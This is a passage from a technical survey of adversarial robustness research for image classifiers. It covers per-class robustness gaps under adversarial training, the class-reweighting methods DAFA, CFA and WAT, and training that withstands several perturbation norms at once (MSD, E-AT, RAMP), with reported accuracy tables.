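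On Cityscapes images at a radius of 0.1, this method certified a correct label for 81.8 per cent of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, on a different network, certified 83.1 per cent but took about 62 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.17, SegCertify certified 84.8 per cent and this method 77.3 per cent. Massena and colleagues also offer a version that compares the altered output with the original output instead of the true labels, so it can be used on new, unlabelled images.

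Their networks use classes with no hierarchy, but a single pass could still check both a loose and a strict criterion, as with SortNet. The certified radius for "vehicle" would depend on the gap between the top class's score and the highest score among the non-vehicle classes.

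## How similar classes fare under adversarial training

Adversarial training with one radius for all classes protects some classes better than others. CIFAR-10 has as many photographs of cats as of cars, but an attacker succeeds far more often on the cats. Several research groups have designed training methods to narrow this gap, mostly between 2020 and 2024 and on small image collections. These methods try to strengthen the classes that have close neighbours, whereas Wang and colleagues did nearly the opposite by loosening the criterion between similar classes.

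### Gaps between classes

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Tian, Kuang and colleagues measured accuracy on each class under attack for six image datasets. On MNIST, accuracy on the best and worst digits differed by 6 percentage points. The largest gaps were 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), and 80 points on ImageNet.

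The table shows each CIFAR-10 class's accuracy under a PGD attack for four defences: the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and two later variants, MART and HE.

| Class | PGD training | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
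| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Plane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Car | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |

The ranking hardly depends on the attack or the defence. Tian and colleagues also used FGSM, the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack and two attacks that need no access to the network's parameters. In all 20 combinations of attack and defence, cats were the weakest class and cars the strongest. In 19 of them, the four weakest classes were cats, deer, dogs and birds.

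The size of the gap depends on the attack. Replacing FGSM with PGD lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 16 points for cats but only 10 for cars. Even PGD can miss part of the gap if a network gives several classes similar probabilities, because the attack then pushes the image towards all of them. Tian and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a constant before computing the attack's loss, which leaves the predicted label unchanged but makes the attack push mainly towards the highest-scoring wrong class. With a factor of 50, the HE network's overall accuracy under attack fell from 60.7 to 50.4 per cent, with drops of 25 points for deer and 7.5 for cars.

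In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether the pattern comes from the network or from the data. They wrote down their plan before running the experiments. For each network, they recorded how far every class lay above or below the average accuracy, then compared these profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. Different architectures had similarities above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay left the similarity above 0.97. Most of these networks had ordinary training, but five adversarially trained ImageNet networks were at least as similar to each other, with values above 0.92.

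The data seem to determine which classes are weak, and adversarial training widens the gaps. Tian and colleagues found that the variance between classes on CIFAR-10 was 28 times as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training. The weakest class can still change with the kind of disturbance. When Benz and colleagues tested a network on frosted or pixelated images instead of adversarial ones, it did worse on dogs than on cats.

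### Where the mistakes go

Tian and colleagues counted the labels that a TRADES network gave to the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set, before and after their strengthened attack.

| Label given to a cat | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Any vehicle | 42 | 97 |

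Under attack, 87 per cent of the wrong labels are other animals. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the figure would be 56 per cent. "Dog" alone accounts for a third of them.

Whether cats count as a weak class depends on the criterion. Under attack, only 26 per cent of cat images keep the label "cat", but 90 per cent keep the label of some animal. The 90 per cent figure is probably too high, because the attack did not aim for vehicle labels, and Ma and colleagues found that untargeted attacks miss many mistakes between groups.

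A network that mistakes one class for another usually makes the reverse mistake too. In the confusion matrices of Benz and colleagues, cats labelled "dog" and dogs labelled "cat" are about equally common. On CIFAR-100, their network often confused the five classes of people with one another but almost never with reptiles.

Some of this similarity comes from the image backgrounds rather than the animals. Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat images had plain white backgrounds, so they gave all the cat test images a white background. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2 to 40.3 per cent, and the number of cats labelled "dog" fell from 254 to 136. Without an attack, accuracy rose by only 3 points. They also gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds and found that, under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background colour. The cat result may overstate the effect, since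 an attacker can only darken a white pixel. Changing the background is not a usable defence, because they edited only images they already knew were cats.

### Do neighbours trade robustness?

A model may confuse cats and dogs because one class's robustness comes at the other's expense, or simply because both are hard to recognise. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change something about one class and measure the effect on the other.

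Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. They first took 200 cat images that an attack had made the network classify as "dog", removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network. Of these images, 119 became robust. Some recovery was inevitable because the new network could not output "dog", but the attacker could still have pushed the images into any of eight other wrong classes. The attack's failure on the 119 images suggests that dog had been the only wrong class close to them.

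The other experiment kept all ten classes. In TRADES, the parameter β weights the penalty for outputs that change under attack. Tian and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 0.5 for dogs and left it at 6 for every other class. Accuracy under attack fell from 43.0 to 34.1 per cent for dogs and rose from 26.2 to 33.6 per cent for cats. This is the most direct evidence of a transfer between similar classes, because the training of cats had not changed.

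Chance could still explain part of it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *CFA* that the weakest class's accuracy under attack often changes by nearly 10 points from one training epoch to the next, while overall accuracy changes by less than 1. In one run, accuracy under attack was 53.2 per cent overall and 23.5 per cent for the weakest class at epoch 108, and 52.6 and 28.1 per cent two epochs later. If the boundary between cats and dogs drifts during training, one class will gain as the other loses even with β fixed. The trend that Tian and colleagues plot over several values of β is therefore better evidence than the two end points.

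In this experiment, the dog class kept four-fifths of its robustness with a twelfth of the penalty. Robustness may have spread to it from the other classes, but a small penalty may also be enough by itself. When *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lowered β from 6 to 1 for all classes together, average accuracy under attack fell only from 49.8 to 43.7 per cent. A clean test of spreading would leave some classes out of the attack during training.

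Lee and colleagues also tested how the other classes in a training set affect a class's robustness. They trained one network on cats, dogs, deer, horses and birds, and another on cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. Cats had the lowest accuracy under attack of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Because both networks used the same cat images, the intrinsic difficulty of those images cannot explain the reversal.

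### Why closeness widens the gap

Lee and colleagues support this result with a theorem about two classes. Each of the d input values follows a normal distribution. For the hard class, its mean is η and its standard deviation σ is greater than 1. For the easy class, the mean is −αη and the standard deviation is 1, so a larger α moves the easy class farther away. The attacker can change each value by up to ε, which is smaller than η. For the best linear classifier under this attack, the error on the hard class is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

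−Ag + √((Ag/σ)² + 2 log σ / (σ² − 1)),

where A = 2σ√d / (σ² − 1) and g = (1 + α)η/2 − ε.

The term g is half the distance between the class centres in each input value, minus the attack radius. An attack therefore has the same effect as moving the centres closer together. Lee and colleagues prove that both the hard class's error and the gap between the two classes shrink as α grows.

To see the size of the effect, let σ be 2 and measure distances along the line between the centres, in standard deviations of the easy class. The centres are 4 units apart in a close pair and 6 in a distant pair, and the attack moves every point 1 unit towards the other class. Each row uses the best classifier for its conditions.

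| Pair of classes | Error, hard class | Error, easy class |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, no attack | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Distant, under attack | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Close, no attack | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| Close, under attack | 35.2% | 10.8% |

The attack widens the gap from about 2 to 7 points for the distant pair and from 7 to 24 points for the close pair. This matches the observation that adversarial training magnifies differences already present after ordinary training, most of all between similar classes.

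The gap in the example comes entirely from the hard class's wider spread. If σ were 1, the two errors would be equal at any distance, so the theorem does not show that closeness alone makes a class weak. But with three or more classes, position alone can produce a gap. If three classes with equal spread lie on a line, images from the middle one can be misclassified as either neighbor.

Lee and colleagues also compared the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in networks trained with TRADES. Classes with a greater average distance from the others had higher accuracy under attack, while the spread within a class showed no clear relation to its accuracy. They measured these distances in the network's last hidden layer, so the correlation is partly circular, because a network that cannot tell cats from dogs will also place them close together. Dai and colleagues found that, measured by pixel distance, birds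 and deer are harder to separate than cats and dogs. The five-class experiment is stronger evidence because it does not rely on any measure of distance.

### DAFA's weights and radii

Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) strengthens a hard class mainly at the expense of its close neighbours. It does this because many images of a hard class lie near its boundary with a close neighbour, so a small shift of that boundary protects many of them. Few lie near its boundary with a distant class, so that boundary would have to move much farther for the same gain.

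The network first trains with TRADES for 70 of its 110 epochs. The program then calculates p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to label j on attacked training images of class i. A high p_i(j) indicates that the classes are close. Of any two classes, the one with the lower p_i(i) counts as harder. DAFA moves weight from the easier class to the harder one in proportion to their closeness:

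W_i = 1 + λ × [the sum of p_i(j) p_j(j) over all classes j easier than i − the sum of p_j(i) p_i(i) over all classes j harder than i].

The weight W_i has two uses in the rest of the training. It multiplies the loss on unaltered images of class i, and it multiplies the radius of the attack on them:

The loss for an input x of class y is W_y times the cross-entropy on x, plus β times the maximum difference between the outputs for x and x + δ over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ W_y ε.

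Here is an invented example with three classes, λ = 1 and a basic radius of 8/255:

| True class | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "truck" | Weight | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 10.5/255 |
| Dog | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 6.0/255 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 7.5/255 |

Cats gain 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.28 in weight from dogs but only 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.04 from trucks, and dogs gain 0.03 from trucks. Any weight added to one class is subtracted from another, so the weights always average 1. A method based only on difficulty would take the most weight from trucks, the easiest class.

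### Smaller radii for hard classes

CFA, the method of Wei and colleagues, also gives each class its own radius, but it gives the hard classes a smaller one. After each epoch, the radius for class k becomes

ε_k = (λ₁ + t_k) × ε,

where t_k is the share of training images of class k that the network classified correctly under attack. With λ₁ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a class at 40 per cent gets a radius of 7.2/255 and a class at 80 per cent gets 10.4/255. If a radius is too small, the class becomes easy to defend, t_k rises and the radius grows again.

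Wei and colleagues base their theoretical argument on data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones, except that the strong feature is less reliable for the hard class. Training with a larger radius makes the classifier depend more on the strong feature. Wei and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain point, increasing the radius reduces clean accuracy more and improves robustness less for the hard class than for the easy class.

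Wei and colleagues trained eight CIFAR-10 networks at radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at 8/255. Around epochs 101 to 120, when overall robustness peaked, training at radii above 8/255 improved robustness for the easy classes but reduced it for birds, cats and deer. By epochs 181 to 200, larger radii improved robustness for every class. Wei and colleagues attribute the later gains to reduced overfitting, since by then the networks had begun to lose robustness on new images.

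When CFA is combined with TRADES, it also lowers β for hard classes by a similar formula. To address the large swings between epochs, CFA averages the network's parameters over many epochs, leaving out any in which the weakest class falls below 20 per cent accuracy under attack on a small validation set.

### Weights that follow the worst class

Benz and colleagues tried the simplest remedy. After each epoch, they added 0.05 to the loss weight of every class at or below average accuracy and subtracted 0.05 from the others. Accuracy under attack rose by about 7 points for cats, but the average over all classes fell from 48.8 to 40.2 per cent. The other nine classes therefore lost an average of about 10 points.

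Giving classes fixed weights in the loss worked no better. In ordinary training, multiplying the loss on cats by 10 raised cat accuracy from 83.7 to 84.1 per cent but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9 to 90.8 per cent. Multiplying it by 100 raised cat accuracy to 97.0 per cent but lowered overall accuracy to 60.9 per cent.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, treat the choice of weights as a repeated game between the training program and an opponent who picks the class with the highest loss. The weight of class k in epoch t is proportional to

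exp(η × the sum of the class's validation losses in all earlier epochs).

If the loss for cats were 1 higher than the loss for trucks in every epoch and η were 0.1, cats would have 2.7 times the weight of trucks after ten epochs. The game also includes the overall loss as an eleventh "class", so the program takes average performance into account, but it does not use the similarity between classes.

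Li and Liu prove a bound on the worst class's validation loss that tightens as training continues. The bound uses each class's best epoch separately, so it does not guarantee that any single epoch produces a network that is good for all classes.

They also propose a score for comparing methods, ρ, which is the relative gain in the worst class's accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. If the worst class rises from 20 to 30 per cent and the average falls from 50 to 45, ρ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The same gain raises the score more when the worst class starts very low. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, DAFA raised the worst class from 1.33 to 2.33 per cent, a gain of one image. This gives a ρ of 0.73, higher than its 0.42 on CIFAR-10.

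### What the weakest class gains and the others lose

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an 18-layer network and an adaptive attack about as strong as AutoAttack. The table includes FRL, an earlier method that raises the loss weight and radius of classes that fall too far behind.

| Training | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
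|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 71.9% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 65.2% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 70.6% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

DAFA raises the worst class by 9 points and lowers the average over ten classes by less than 1. Cats gain at least 9.2 points and the average falls by 0.75, so the other nine classes must lose about 17 points in total, or an average of nearly 2 each. By design, most of this loss should fall on the other animals. Lee and colleagues show results for individual classes only in charts.

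By the same calculation, WAT's trade-off looks worse than DAFA's. Compared with TRADES under WAT's own training schedule, the worst class gains 7 points and the other nine lose about 33 in total. DAFA's better trade-off fits the idea that taking robustness from similar classes is more efficient than taking it from all classes. But the methods also differ in when they start to intervene and how far their weights can move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity.

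WAT's gain also depends on the strength of the attack. Li and Liu report that WAT raised accuracy on the worst class from 25.2 to 36.6 per cent under a 100-step PGD attack. Under the stronger attack in the table, WAT reaches only 28.6 per cent, and its gain over TRADES shrinks from 11 points to 7.

Most of CFA's gain comes from averaging the parameters, not from its class-specific settings. When Lee and colleagues added its parts one at a time to TRADES, the worst class had these accuracies under attack:

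| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.9% | 20.4% |
| With class-specific radii and β | 49.8% | 22.6% |
| With ordinary averaging as well | 51.0% | 23.2% |
| With averaging that skips unfair epochs | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA with ordinary averaging | 50.6% | 30.0% |

Only the radii and the values of β in the second row treat classes differently during training, and they account for about 2 of the 7 points. The rest comes from choosing which checkpoints to keep from a fluctuating training run. Since averaging also helps DAFA's overall accuracy, the two approaches are compatible.

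The improvements are smaller on other datasets. On STL-10, DAFA raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 7.7 to 10.7 per cent, which is still very low, and lowered the average from 31.4 to 30.0 per cent.

### Larger or smaller radii?

DAFA enlarges the radius for cats and CFA reduces it, yet both papers report that cats benefit. The contradiction is smaller than it appears, because class-specific radii contribute little to either method. Of DAFA's 9-point gain, the loss weights alone achieve 6.8 points and the radii alone 2.3. The table shows how the radii by themselves change the worst class's accuracy under attack:

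| Basic method | Radius for hard classes | Worst class before | Worst class after | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Larger | 21.3% | 23.6% | Lee and colleagues |
| TRADES | Smaller | 21.7% | 22.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| PGD training | Larger | 18.3% | 15.2% | Lee and colleagues |
| PGD training | Smaller | 20.1% | 22.8% | Wei and colleagues |

In both papers, hard classes do better with a smaller radius under PGD training. Under TRADES, both changes seem to help slightly, although the 0.8-point gain from smaller radii is close to the variation between runs.

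Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the images each method trains on. PGD training uses only altered images. If the attack on cats is large, the network learns to label distant points "cat" but may assign the region around the original photographs to a third class. Clean accuracy for the weakest class did fall, from 64.6 to 54.9 per cent. TRADES also trains on the unaltered images, which keeps that region labelled "cat". To check this explanation, they modified PGD training to use random points between the original and altered images. Larger radii for hard classes then raised the worst class's accuracy by about 2 points.

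Training a class with a larger radius therefore does not reliably make it more robust, which matters when using a table of radii directly as attack sizes. In certified training, a larger radius in the loss sets a stricter requirement, but in adversarial training it also changes which images the network learns from, and this can make the class less robust.

### Opposite answers to similarity

Wang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both start from the observation that similar classes compete for robustness, but they respond differently because they count different mistakes. For Lee and colleagues, a cat labelled "dog" is as much a failure as a cat labelled "truck", so most of the improvement has to come from the boundary between cats and dogs. With a loose criterion inside the animal group, most of those failures would no longer count, and improving that boundary would gain little.

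In DAFA and CFA, the radius depends only on the true class, whereas Wang and colleagues use pairwise radii. In the three-class example, DAFA trains dogs at 6/255 against every mistake, including "truck", to help cats. A group-based criterion would keep dogs at 8/255 against "truck" and loosen only the requirement against "cat".

An engineer who needs a strict criterion between groups should therefore check how a fairness method affects it. Per-class accuracy, the main measure in all of these papers, is not enough for this check because it counts a dog misclassified as a cat the same as a dog misclassified as a truck.

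## One model against several kinds of perturbation

A model can also face several criteria because attackers can change a picture in different ways. One attacker adds faint noise to the whole picture, another repaints a handful of pixels, and a third rotates it slightly. Researchers give each kind of change its own measure and limit, and the limit is usually the same for every pair of classes. They then ask whether one network can withstand all the kinds of change within those limits.

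### Nested and non-nested criteria

Suppose an engineer requires robustness at both 2/255 and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, for every pair of classes. The larger radius allows every change that the smaller one does, so the two criteria are nested, and a model that meets the strict one also meets the loose one.

Criteria in different norms usually are not. The ℓ∞ norm limits the largest single change, while the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can spend an ℓ1 budget on a few large ones. The ℓ2 norm lies between the two. Studies on CIFAR-10 commonly set the limits at 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, with colour values between 0 and 1. Here are three ways to change the 3,072 values of an image:

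| Change | ℓ∞ size (limit 0.031) | ℓ2 size (limit 0.5) | ℓ1 size (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 12 values move from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| One value moves by 26/255 and the rest by 2/255 | 0.102 | 0.45 | 24.2 |

Each change stays within one limit and exceeds the other two, so no criterion here implies another. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) state that, for inputs with d values, neither the ℓ1 region nor the ℓ∞ region contains the other when the ℓ1 radius ε₁ lies between the ℓ∞ radius ε∞ and d × ε∞. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this holds for any ℓ1 radius between 0.03 and 96.4.

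The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change in every norm. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy for a single norm, and it can be far lower. A network that withstood only ℓ∞ attacks on half of the images and only ℓ1 attacks on the other half would have 50% accuracy for each norm but a union accuracy of zero.

### When one kind of robustness excludes another

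Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that two robustness criteria can each be achievable even when no single model can meet both. They used the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones.

In the earlier illustration with 10,000 weak features, a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95 per cent accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.08, but an ℓ1 attack of size 2 defeats it by moving that feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that averages the weak features withstands the ℓ1 attack but fails under the ℓ∞ attack, because reversing the average takes a change of 0.08 to each feature, which adds up to 800 in the ℓ1 norm but is only 0.08 in the ℓ∞ norm.

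No classifier can avoid this problem. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example of class +1, the strong feature still points to +1 and the weak ones point to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example of class −1, the result follows exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one altered example is wrong for the other. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100 per cent, and the average error under the strongest attacks is at least one half, which is the error of a program that always answers +1.

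Tramèr and Boneh also prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts, which an attacker can use to hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If the attacker can move the strong feature to N positions, the average error is at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

CIFAR-10 photographs probably leave more room than this. None of the three limits in the table lets an attacker move an image more than 3.46 in the ℓ2 norm, so two images more than 6.92 apart cannot be turned into the same picture. Dai and colleagues measured an average distance of 8.22 from a deer image to the nearest image of another class. Some pairs are closer than that, but the distances between images alone seem unlikely to explain most of the losses below.

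### The loss against specialist networks

Tramèr and Boneh adapted adversarial training in two ways. Both strategies run a separate attack on every training image for each kind of perturbation. The worst-case strategy trains the model only on the altered version of each image with the highest loss, and the average strategy trains it on all the altered versions.

They compared the results with specialist networks, each trained against one kind of attack. These are the accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with limits of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1:

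| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average strategy | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst-case strategy | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If combining the criteria had no drawback, one network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2 per cent. The worst-case strategy falls 5 points short of that, but clean accuracy barely changes. The strategy's union accuracy is only slightly below its ℓ1 accuracy, whereas it would be about 41 per cent if the two kinds of failure were independent. Most images are therefore robust to both attacks or to neither.

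Both combined networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training images, so they could meet both criteria on those images. As with a single ℓ∞ criterion, the difficulty is getting robustness to carry over to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they can't learn features that withstand both attacks.

MNIST was harder. With limits of 0.3, 2 and 10 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, the weakest specialist withstood the kind of attack it was trained against on 71.8 per cent of digits, but the worst-case strategy reached a union accuracy of only 52.4 per cent. Part of the reason is gradient masking, where a network blocks the attacks used in training without becoming robust. The ℓ∞ specialist learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in MNIST are black, so a slight change to one of them has no effect on the output, and an attacker can't use the gradient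 to find which pixels to change a lot. This network withstood gradient-based ℓ2 attacks on 78.1 per cent of digits, but an attack that needs no gradients cut the figure to 14.0 per cent. The networks trained on all three norms also learned to ignore low pixel values.

An attacker can also combine kinds of change, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent for a network trained against ℓ∞ noise and rotations. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise had less effect, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing two norms in this way does not strengthen the attack on a linear classifier.

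### One attack that searches the whole union

Separate attacks cannot switch from one kind of change to another partway through. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, therefore built a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each round has three steps:

1. From the current altered image, take one trial step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves all values by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
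2. Move each trial image back within the limit for its norm, if necessary.
3. Keep the trial image with the highest loss and start the next round from it.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and the usual ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, the reported union accuracy was 47.0 per cent for MSD, 40.6 per cent for the average strategy and 34.9 per cent for the worst-case strategy.

Croce and Hein did not find the same advantage over the worst-case strategy. They trained 18-layer networks with each method at nearly the same limits and tested them with a different set of attacks:

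| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Average strategy | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst-case strategy | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
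| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

The worst-case strategy does as well as MSD here, so poor tuning may explain its weak result in the earlier comparison. Maini and colleagues found the worst-case strategy hard to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 40 per cent union accuracy in only a tenth of the configurations they tried, whereas MSD exceeded 50 per cent in about 40 per cent of them. MSD's main benefit may be that it works more reliably.

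The table also shows how much accuracy a model loses when it must meet the extra criteria. Compared with the ℓ∞ specialist, the worst-case strategy loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of ℓ∞ accuracy, but its union accuracy is 44.0 per cent, compared with the specialist's 6.3 per cent. The losses are larger relative to the ℓ1 specialist, at 5.5 points of clean accuracy and 10.9 points of ℓ1 accuracy.

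### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein's own method, E-AT, leaves out the ℓ2 attack. The reason is geometric. If a linear classifier gives the right answer at two altered images, it also gives the right answer everywhere on the line between them. Robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes therefore extends to all mixtures of the two, and these mixtures include every ℓ2 change up to a radius of about

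√(ε₁ × ε∞) = √(12 × 0.0314) ≈ 0.61.

The exact formula gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.614 (the paper prints 0.6178), which is more than the 0.5 that the ℓ2 criterion requires. Without the mixtures, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions would guarantee robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.22. Neural networks with ReLU activations are linear in pieces, though not overall, so Croce and Hein expected the rule to hold roughly for them too.

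For each batch of images, E-AT runs only one attack, ℓ1 or ℓ∞. It chooses at random, favouring the attack that currently succeeds more often. If the network failed on 60 per cent of images under ℓ1 attacks and 40 per cent under ℓ∞ attacks, E-AT would choose ℓ1 for about 60 per cent of batches. An epoch took 160 seconds with E-AT, compared with 306 for MSD and 466 for the worst-case strategy.

Fine-tuning with E-AT takes little computation, so it is practical for large networks already trained for one norm. Croce and Hein took the most robust ℓ∞ network in their comparison, a 70-layer model, and trained it with E-AT for three more epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1 to 58.3 per cent, its ℓ2 accuracy from 66.9 to 78.2 per cent and its union accuracy from 8.1 to 51.2 per cent. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6 to 54.3 per cent. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of a small vision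 transformer from 2.7 to 26.7 per cent and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8 to 68.0 per cent.

Training on several norms also helped against changes that training had not included. Croce and Hein tested eight of these, including repainted patches, fog, snow and distortions of JPEG compression. A network trained with E-AT withstood all eight on only 15.9 per cent of images, but this was almost twice the 8.6 per cent achieved by the best network trained on a single norm.

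### What happens when the radii change

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) adds two parts to the worst-case strategy. It attacks each image in the two norms with the largest permitted regions. When the network classifies the image correctly under the first attack, an extra loss term pulls its output under the second attack towards the same answer. This is meant to stop the network from losing robustness in the first norm while it learns the second. RAMP also runs ordinary training alongside adversarial training. It compares their updates layer by layer and mixes part of the ordinary update into the adversarial one wherever the two point in similar directions.

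At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, this makes little difference. RAMP's union accuracy was 44.0 per cent, the same as that of the worst-case strategy in Croce and Hein's table, and putting more weight on the extra loss raised RAMP's accuracy to 44.6. The gains were larger with fine-tuning. Jiang and Singh report a union accuracy of 53.3 per cent for RAMP and 51.6 for E-AT on the 70-layer network.

The ImageNet comparison is less certain. Jiang and Singh report union accuracies of 20.9 per cent for RAMP and 17.8 per cent for E-AT on a 50-layer network, but Croce and Hein had reported 21.7 per cent for E-AT on what appears to be the same starting network. Different attacks or test images could explain the discrepancy, and without a shared test it is unclear which method is better.

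RAMP's tests with other radii are more informative about strict and loose criteria. These are the results for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10:

| Limits for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 87.2% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3% | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
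| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | E-AT | 83.5% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |

Loosening the ℓ∞ criterion from 8/255 to 2/255 raises RAMP's clean accuracy by 4 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by almost 11, which about matches the ℓ1 specialist (85.9 and 59.5 per cent). One network can therefore combine a strict ℓ1 criterion with a loose ℓ∞ criterion and lose almost no clean or ℓ1 accuracy, even though neither criterion implies the other. The ℓ1 specialist may already be fairly robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, in which case the loose criterion adds little.

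The last two rows test the geometric argument behind E-AT. An ℓ2 radius of 1.5 is well above 0.61, so robustness to the two extreme norms should no longer be enough to ensure ℓ2 robustness. E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy is 25.5 per cent, compared with 37.2 for RAMP, which includes the ℓ2 attack in its training. The stricter ℓ2 criterion lowers RAMP's clean accuracy by nearly 8 points.

### Results from 2026

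Newer work still builds on *RAMP*. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and claims the best union accuracy so far at the first and last sets of limits in the table above. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and a router that chooses how to use them for each image. It reports a union accuracy of 18.23 per cent on CIFAR-100, against 15.21 for MSD, a method from 2019. On ImageNet-100, a subset with a hundred classes, it reports a union accuracy of 39.65 per cent, against MSD's 35.84. Its clean accuracy there is 73.58 per cent.

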